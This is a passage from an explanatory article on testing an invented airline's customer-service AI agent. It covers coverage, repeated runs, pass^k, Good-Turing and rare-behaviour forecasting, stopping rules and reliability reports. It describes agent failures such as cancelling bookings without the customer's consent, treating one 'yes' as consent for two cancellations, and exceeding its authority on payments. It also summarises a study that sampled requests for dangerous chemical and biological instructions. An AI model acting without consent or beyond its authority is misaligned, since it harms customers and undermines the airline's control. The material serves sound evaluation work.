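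Coverage can also stop a generator from writing hundreds of versions of the same question. This helps when nobody knows where the faults are, even if coverage can't predict how many the tests will find. For this, the list should include things that could fail separately. Testing the refund rule on both sides of the 24-hour limit is more useful than testing it twice with different slang.

A company that wants to know whether higher coverage finds more faults in its own agent can copy the design of Inozemtseva and Holmes on a small scale. For the airline, a tester could collect 300 checked tests, plant 20 varied faults, and run every test several times on the original agent and on each mutant. Software can then draw thousands of random suites of 50 tests from the recorded results, without running more conversations. If the suites that cover more policy conditions also kill more mutants, the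 airline has some evidence that its list is worth covering. If they don't, the tester should look at the surviving mutants to see whether the list leaves something out or the oracle misses the faults.

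## What full coverage leaves untested and when to stop

Even if every item on the invented airline's coverage list has at least one test and every test passes, the agent can still fail customers, because full coverage leaves four kinds of gap.

The list of behaviours to test may be incomplete. Suppose two sisters share a booking and one asks the agent to cancel it. If the list covers consent but not whose consent is needed, no test checks whether the agent keeps the other sister's seat. Ordinary software has the same problem. A service called OSS-Fuzz continuously fuzzes many open-source libraries, which means it sends them huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* describes a component that OSS-Fuzz did not cover, although it came by default with the document viewers Evince and Papers and was installed on millions of systems.

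The agent may also fail only sometimes. If it skips the consent question in 2 out of 100 cancellations, a single test of the consent rule will probably pass.

Some failures occur only with a combination of items or a particular conversation history. For example, a customer with two bookings agrees to cancel QX41, then asks what they would get for cancelling QX57, and the agent treats the earlier "yes" as consent for both. Separate tests of the two requests would pass, and there are too many possible sequences to test them all.

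Finally, customers make requests that no tester imagined. For example, a customer might paste in a travel agency's message promising a full refund and ask the airline's agent to confirm it. A tester could list every rule in the policy and still miss this request, because the policy describes only what the agent must do.

The policy's owner can often spot a missing behaviour by reading the list, and customer logs are the best source of unexpected requests. To catch failures that happen only sometimes, the tester has to repeat tests, and can calculate how many repeats are needed.

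### How many runs a rare failure needs

If an agent fails on a path with probability $p$, the chance that $n$ independent runs all pass is $(1-p)^n$. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, the tester needs enough runs to bring this below 5%:

| Failure rate on the path | Chance that one run passes | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 29 |
| 2% | 98% | 149 |
| 1% | 99% | 299 |
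| 0.1% | 99.9% | 2,995 |

When no run has failed, the same calculation gives an upper limit on the true failure rate. After $n$ clean runs, that limit is about $3/n$ with 95% confidence, which statisticians call the rule of three. The limit is 5% after 60 clean runs and 1% after 300. If the judge misses a fifth of real failures, the limit after 300 runs rises to 1.25%.

The runs must be able to vary as they would with customers. If the tester fixes the model's random settings, 149 runs may be one conversation repeated 149 times. The limit on the failure rate also applies only to whatever the tester repeated. Three hundred clean conversations drawn at random from customer traffic put the overall failure rate below 1%. But if only five of those customers looked up their booking by surname, the failure rate for surname lookups could still be as high as 45%.

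Running each of 48 items 149 times takes 7,152 conversations. It makes sense to use most of them to test actions that lose a customer money or a flight, and to run harmless baggage questions a few times each.

### Success on every attempt

An average success rate doesn't show whether an agent is dependable. Suppose one agent always completes seven of ten tasks and never completes the other three, while another has a 70% chance on every task. Both average 70%, but their failures need different repairs. The benchmark measure pass^k separates them. It is the probability that the agent completes a task in all $k$ independent attempts, averaged over $T$ tasks:

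$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t^{\,k}$$

Here $p_t$ is the agent's success rate on task $t$. For four attempts, the first agent still scores 70%, and the other scores 0.7⁴, or 24%. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) contrasts this metric with the similarly named pass@k, which requires only one success in $k$ attempts. Pass@k suits a programmer who can discard bad answers, but an airline can't process a customer's cancellation four times and keep the best result.

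The original τ-bench paper introduced pass^k in 2024. GPT-4o completed fewer than half of the benchmark's tasks, and its pass^8 on the retail tasks was below 25%. In early 2026, Shi and colleagues reported a best pass^1 of 25.5% and a best pass^4 of 13.4% for the simulated bank. On 1 December 2026, Qwen3.8 Max had the best score on Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, at 51.3%. The leaderboard doesn't report pass^k, and an agent that averages 51.3% could have a pass^4 anywhere from 7% to 51.3%.

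*SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts these tests to Southeast Asian languages, divides pass^k by the average success rate. The ratio is the chance that an agent that succeeds at a task once will also succeed on its next $k-1$ attempts at that task. If Shi and colleagues' two best figures come from the same agent, its ratio for four attempts is about 0.53, so a tester who saw it pass once would have had a slightly better than even chance of seeing it pass the next three times.

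Agents with high average success rates can still differ widely in consistency. On Princeton University's *Benchmark* page, the two highest-ranked agents succeed 83.1% and 78.5% of the time on the 26 airline tasks left after faulty ones were removed, but their consistency scores are 0.77 and 0.50. The published figures fit five runs per task and a score equal to the share of tasks with the same result every time. If that reading is right, the first agent completed 17 to 20 tasks on all five runs, and the second only 10 to 13.

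### Estimating what nobody has seen yet

Repeating tests measures failures on paths the tester already knows. For paths not yet found, Böhme's *STADS* (2018) borrowed a method from ecology. A biologist who has caught many species only once can expect the next catch to include a new one, but a new one is unlikely if every species has turned up dozens of times.

The Good-Turing estimate puts a number on this. Alan Turing developed the idea while breaking Enigma codes, and I. J. Good published it. If $f_1$ types have appeared exactly once in $n$ observations, the chance that the next observation shows a new type is about

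$$\hat{U} = \frac{f_1}{n}$$

Suppose a tester samples 200 of the airline's dialogues and assigns each to one outcome type, such as "correct refund figure", "cancelled without consent" or "asked for a booking that the customer had already named". If five types appear exactly once, new types turn up at an estimated rate of 5/200, or 2.5%, because five of the dialogues would each show a new type to someone who had seen only the other 199.

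The estimate is rough with so few dialogues. *STADS* cites a guarantee that the mean squared error is below $1/n$. For 200 dialogues, this allows a typical error of up to seven percentage points, far more than the estimate itself. The error is usually smaller. If three other types appeared exactly twice, the error is about 1.7 points by a standard approximation.

When no dialogue has failed so far, the estimate is also an approximate upper limit on the chance that the next one will fail, because any failure would be a new type. This holds only if the types describe outcomes. If the tester records only "asked about a refund", a dialogue with a false promise of $240 will be counted under a type already seen, and the estimate will not include the chance of such a failure.

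The formula also needs care when one dialogue can show several new things. Suppose the tester records tools and rules instead of one outcome type, and a dialogue about a cat on a group booking touches six items that no other dialogue does. If four other dialogues each touch one such item, the formula gives 10/200, or 5%, although only five dialogues contain a unique item. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, count the dialogues (in their case, program runs) that contain such items, which gives 2.5%.

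They tested the change on eight programs. For the database program SQLite, the true chance of a discovery fell below one in 1,000 after 6.4 minutes on average. A tester relying on the Good-Turing estimate would have stopped after 356 minutes, and one relying on the revised estimate after 7.2. Both estimates overstate the chance of finding an actual bug, since most new behaviour is harmless. On four programs with known crashes, the revised estimate was still roughly 40 to 350 times too high. Overestimating is safer than underestimating, but it makes the airline's 2.5% a poor forecast of new failures.

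### Why adaptive tests break the estimate

Good-Turing assumes independent sampling, in which each dialogue is drawn from the same source regardless of earlier results. Most of the adversarial generators in earlier sections use earlier results to choose new dialogues. STELLAR recombines requests that have already failed, so the same types keep recurring. Few types appear only once, and the estimate of what remains unseen falls even though large areas are unexplored. A coverage tracker avoids what it has already tested, so nearly every type appears only once and the estimate stays high.

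Modern fuzzers keep any input that reaches new code and vary it further, which makes a given error more likely to appear as the run continues. Fuzzing researchers call this adaptive bias. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* that estimators designed for independent inputs substantially underestimate the risk in such runs. An engineer who relies on them might need to test for orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended level of risk.

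Corrections for adaptive bias are still crude. In Lee and Böhme's adaptive runs, one existing correction underestimated the chance of a discovery by a factor of more than 2,000 on average, while their own overestimated it by a factor of about 30. A proposed stopping rule is to wait until the number of items seen exactly once equals the number seen exactly twice, on the theory that adaptive bias is small by then. *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) presents a plan to test the rule, partly on artificial programs whose reachable code is known in advance. Until there are results, testers have little reason to rely on the rule for dialogues.

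*An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) raises a more basic objection. It argues that fuzzing provides little or no evidence about undiscovered flaws, because program outputs aren't independent and it is often unclear whether two crashes have the same cause. The point about causes applies strongly to conversations. If a colleague decides that two of the airline's five rare types are the same, only three types appeared once, and the estimate drops from 2.5% to 1.5%. If the colleague treats every wording as its own type, the estimate rises to 100%.

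A tester can avoid adaptive bias by keeping two sets of dialogues. The adaptive search finds failures, and a separate random sample from customer logs, or from a simulated user with fixed settings, provides the estimate. Two people should independently sort part of the sample to see how much the estimate depends on who sorts it.

### Forecasting failures that small tests miss

An agent that handles a million conversations will receive stranger messages than any test suite contains. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict from a small sample how likely the worst of those messages are to produce an unwanted behaviour. They measured the probability that each sampled message produces the behaviour, rather than recording a single pass or failure. Even if every sampled message passes when sent once, some are more likely to fail than others,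 and the tester can extrapolate from those.

Suppose the airline sends 1,000 customer messages to its agent many times each. The worst 1% of messages cause a cancellation without consent at least 0.1% of the time, and the worst message does so 1% of the time. The method converts each probability $p$ into the score $-\log(-\log p)$ and assumes that the score of the worst message rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of messages. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores. With just these two points, the forecast is:

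| Number of messages | Failure rate of the worst one | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 4.6% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 13% | Forecast |

Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 requests for dangerous instructions about each of 19 chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes and models in their main comparison, 72% were. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

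An error of a factor of ten matters a lot to an airline, since the true rate behind a 1% forecast could be 0.1% or 10%. Most of these experiments also measured the probability of one fixed sentence, which researchers can calculate without generating any replies. A smaller experiment was closer to what an airline would do, sampling 100 to 500 full replies per request. Its forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, and in 75% of cases they correctly predicted whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time.

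The expense is a bigger obstacle for conversational agents. Sending 1,000 messages 100 times each takes 100,000 conversations, though the tester can stop repeating a message once it is clearly not among the worst. The study also assumes that future requests resemble the tested ones. Customers who discover a wording that wins refunds will share it, and the forecast can't account for that. For tests without such shifts, other researchers also use extreme value theory to decide when to stop. *Risk Estimation in Differential Fuzzing via Extreme Value Theory* (2025) extrapolates the largest difference in resource use between program runs from the differences seen so far.

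Many failures can also occur when no single message is likely to cause one. If each conversation has a one in 10,000 chance of a wrongful cancellation, the airline should expect about ten in 100,000 conversations.

### Stopping rules and what they cost

No stopping rule can show that an agent has no faults left, so the choice of rule depends on what the tester wants to know and can afford. The costs below assume a hypothetical price of 20 cents to run and judge each conversation.

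| Stop when | Cost for the airline | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The budget runs out | Whatever the airline has set aside | Gives no estimate of what remains |
| Each of 48 items has had ten runs | $96 | Misses anything off the list and most failures rarer than one in ten |
| A critical test has had 299 clean runs | About $60 per test | Covers only that test |
| The Good-Turing estimate falls below 1% | $40 for every 200 dialogues, plus the time to sort them | Needs a random sample and consistent sorting |
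| The search has found no new kind of failure in 200 tests | $40 for the final 200 tests | The search may be stuck near failures it already knows |

The last rule resembles one that Lee, Tantithamthavorn and Böhme discuss for fuzzing, which is to stop when a run covers fewer than, say, ten new branches of code in 15 minutes. A slow search may mean that little is left to find or that the generator can't produce new kinds of tests. Switching to a different generator for the last 200 tests is an easy way to tell which.

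A rule based on clean runs also becomes less reliable if the tester keeps trying until the rule is satisfied. An agent that fails 1% of the time has a 5% chance of completing 299 runs without a failure. If a developer slightly rewords the prompt after each failure and retests, and the rewording doesn't change the failure rate, the chance that at least one of five versions passes is 23%. The tester should therefore record the unsuccessful attempts too, and restart the count after every repair.

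### Trimming the suite and running it again

A smaller suite leaves more money to repeat each test. In *Coverage-Aware Test Generation for Conversational AI Agents*, merging similar scenarios removed 31% to 37% of them while coverage rose slightly. Deleting tests alone can't raise coverage, so either the merged scenarios contained something new or the judge matched them to queries differently. If the airline cut 300 tests to 200 this way, it could run each one three times for the price of running the old suite twice.

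Trimming a test suite by coverage alone is risky, because suites with the same coverage can detect different faults. The tester should keep tests on both sides of each boundary, along with any test that has exposed a real fault. Extra wordings of a question that the agent has always answered correctly are safer to remove.

Test results apply only to the version of the agent that was tested. A new model can change any behaviour, and so can a new prompt, because the model reads the whole prompt before each reply. For example, adding a paragraph about baggage could make the agent less careful about consent. After either change, it makes sense to run the whole suite at least once and repeat the critical tests in full. The supplier may also update the model without telling the airline, so it is also worth running a small set of tests every week.

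Comparing overall scores before and after a change can miss tasks that got worse, because pass^k may not move if the new version does better on ten tasks and worse on ten others. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* therefore runs each task repeatedly in both versions and compares the results task by task. Suppose the consent test passed 20 of 20 runs before the change and 16 of 20 after it. If the change had made no difference, all four failures would fall in the new version's runs about 5% of the time. With 48 tests, a couple of such drops could easily be chance, so the tester should rerun the affected tests before concluding that the change caused them. The four wrongful cancellations need to be fixed even if the change didn't cause them.

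### What a coverage report should contain

A manager can learn very little from "Coverage: 96%" without the list, the number of runs and the date. A draft standard for banks is a useful model. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, September 2026) proposes a standard document for each agent that a financial institution deploys. Hsu is a former acting head of the US agency that supervises national banks, and the non-profit MLCommons sponsors the proposal.

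Each profile is a limited claim that a test could disprove. It covers how independently the agent acts, in what setting, which actions it may and may not take, and what controls contain it. For example, the claim that a person approves every important action fails if the approval log shows someone clicking "yes" without reading.

Several parts of the profile deal directly with the weaknesses of a coverage percentage:

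- **Floors** are conditions that the agent must meet however good its average is. A payment agent that exceeds its authority fails, even if it handles 99% of transfers correctly.
- **Provenance** records whether each entry comes from a measurement, the agent's configuration, a document or somebody's word, or is missing.
- **Exclusions** name the settings, actions and users that the claim doesn't cover. A separate coverage record flags conditions that nobody tested.
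- **An invalidation list** names the changes that cancel the profile or require new tests, such as a new model, added powers or the removal of a control.

The profile also states who, if anyone, tested the agent. At the lowest of three levels, the bank only compiles its own documents and settings, without running the agent. At the next level the bank runs the tests, and at the highest an independent assessor does. The whole profile gets the level of the part of the claim with the weakest evidence.

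The proposal is a working draft and contains no trial results. It asks for repeated runs but doesn't set a number, and its list of minimum contents has no entry for the judge's error rate. An airline that borrowed the format would have to add both. Its report might look like this:

| Entry | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Version | Booking agent with prompt 14, a named model version and four tools, tested on 1 December with a copy of the booking system |
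| List and source | 48 items: 40 from the November policy and 8 from September's customer logs |
| Coverage | 46 of 48; no test reached the rules for unaccompanied children or lost vouchers |
| Repetitions | 299 runs for each of 6 items that involve money or cancellations; 10 runs for each of the other 40 |
| Failures | None in the 6 critical items; 3 in the others, with links to the conversations |
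| Judge error | On 200 conversations labelled by people, the judge caught 80% of faulty ones and wrongly failed 5% of good ones |
| Sampling | A generator chose the tests for the list. A separate random sample of 200 logged requests suggests a 2.5% chance that the next one shows a new outcome type |
| Known gaps | Customers with several bookings; languages other than English; messages pasted from other companies |
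| Valid until | Any change to the model, prompt, tools or policy, or 1 March at the latest |

With these entries, a reader can work out how high an item's failure rate could still be after a series of clean runs. If a critical item has 299 clean runs and the judge misses a fifth of failures, the estimated upper limit on its failure rate is about 1.25%. An item with ten clean runs could still fail for one customer in four, even if the judge made no mistakes.
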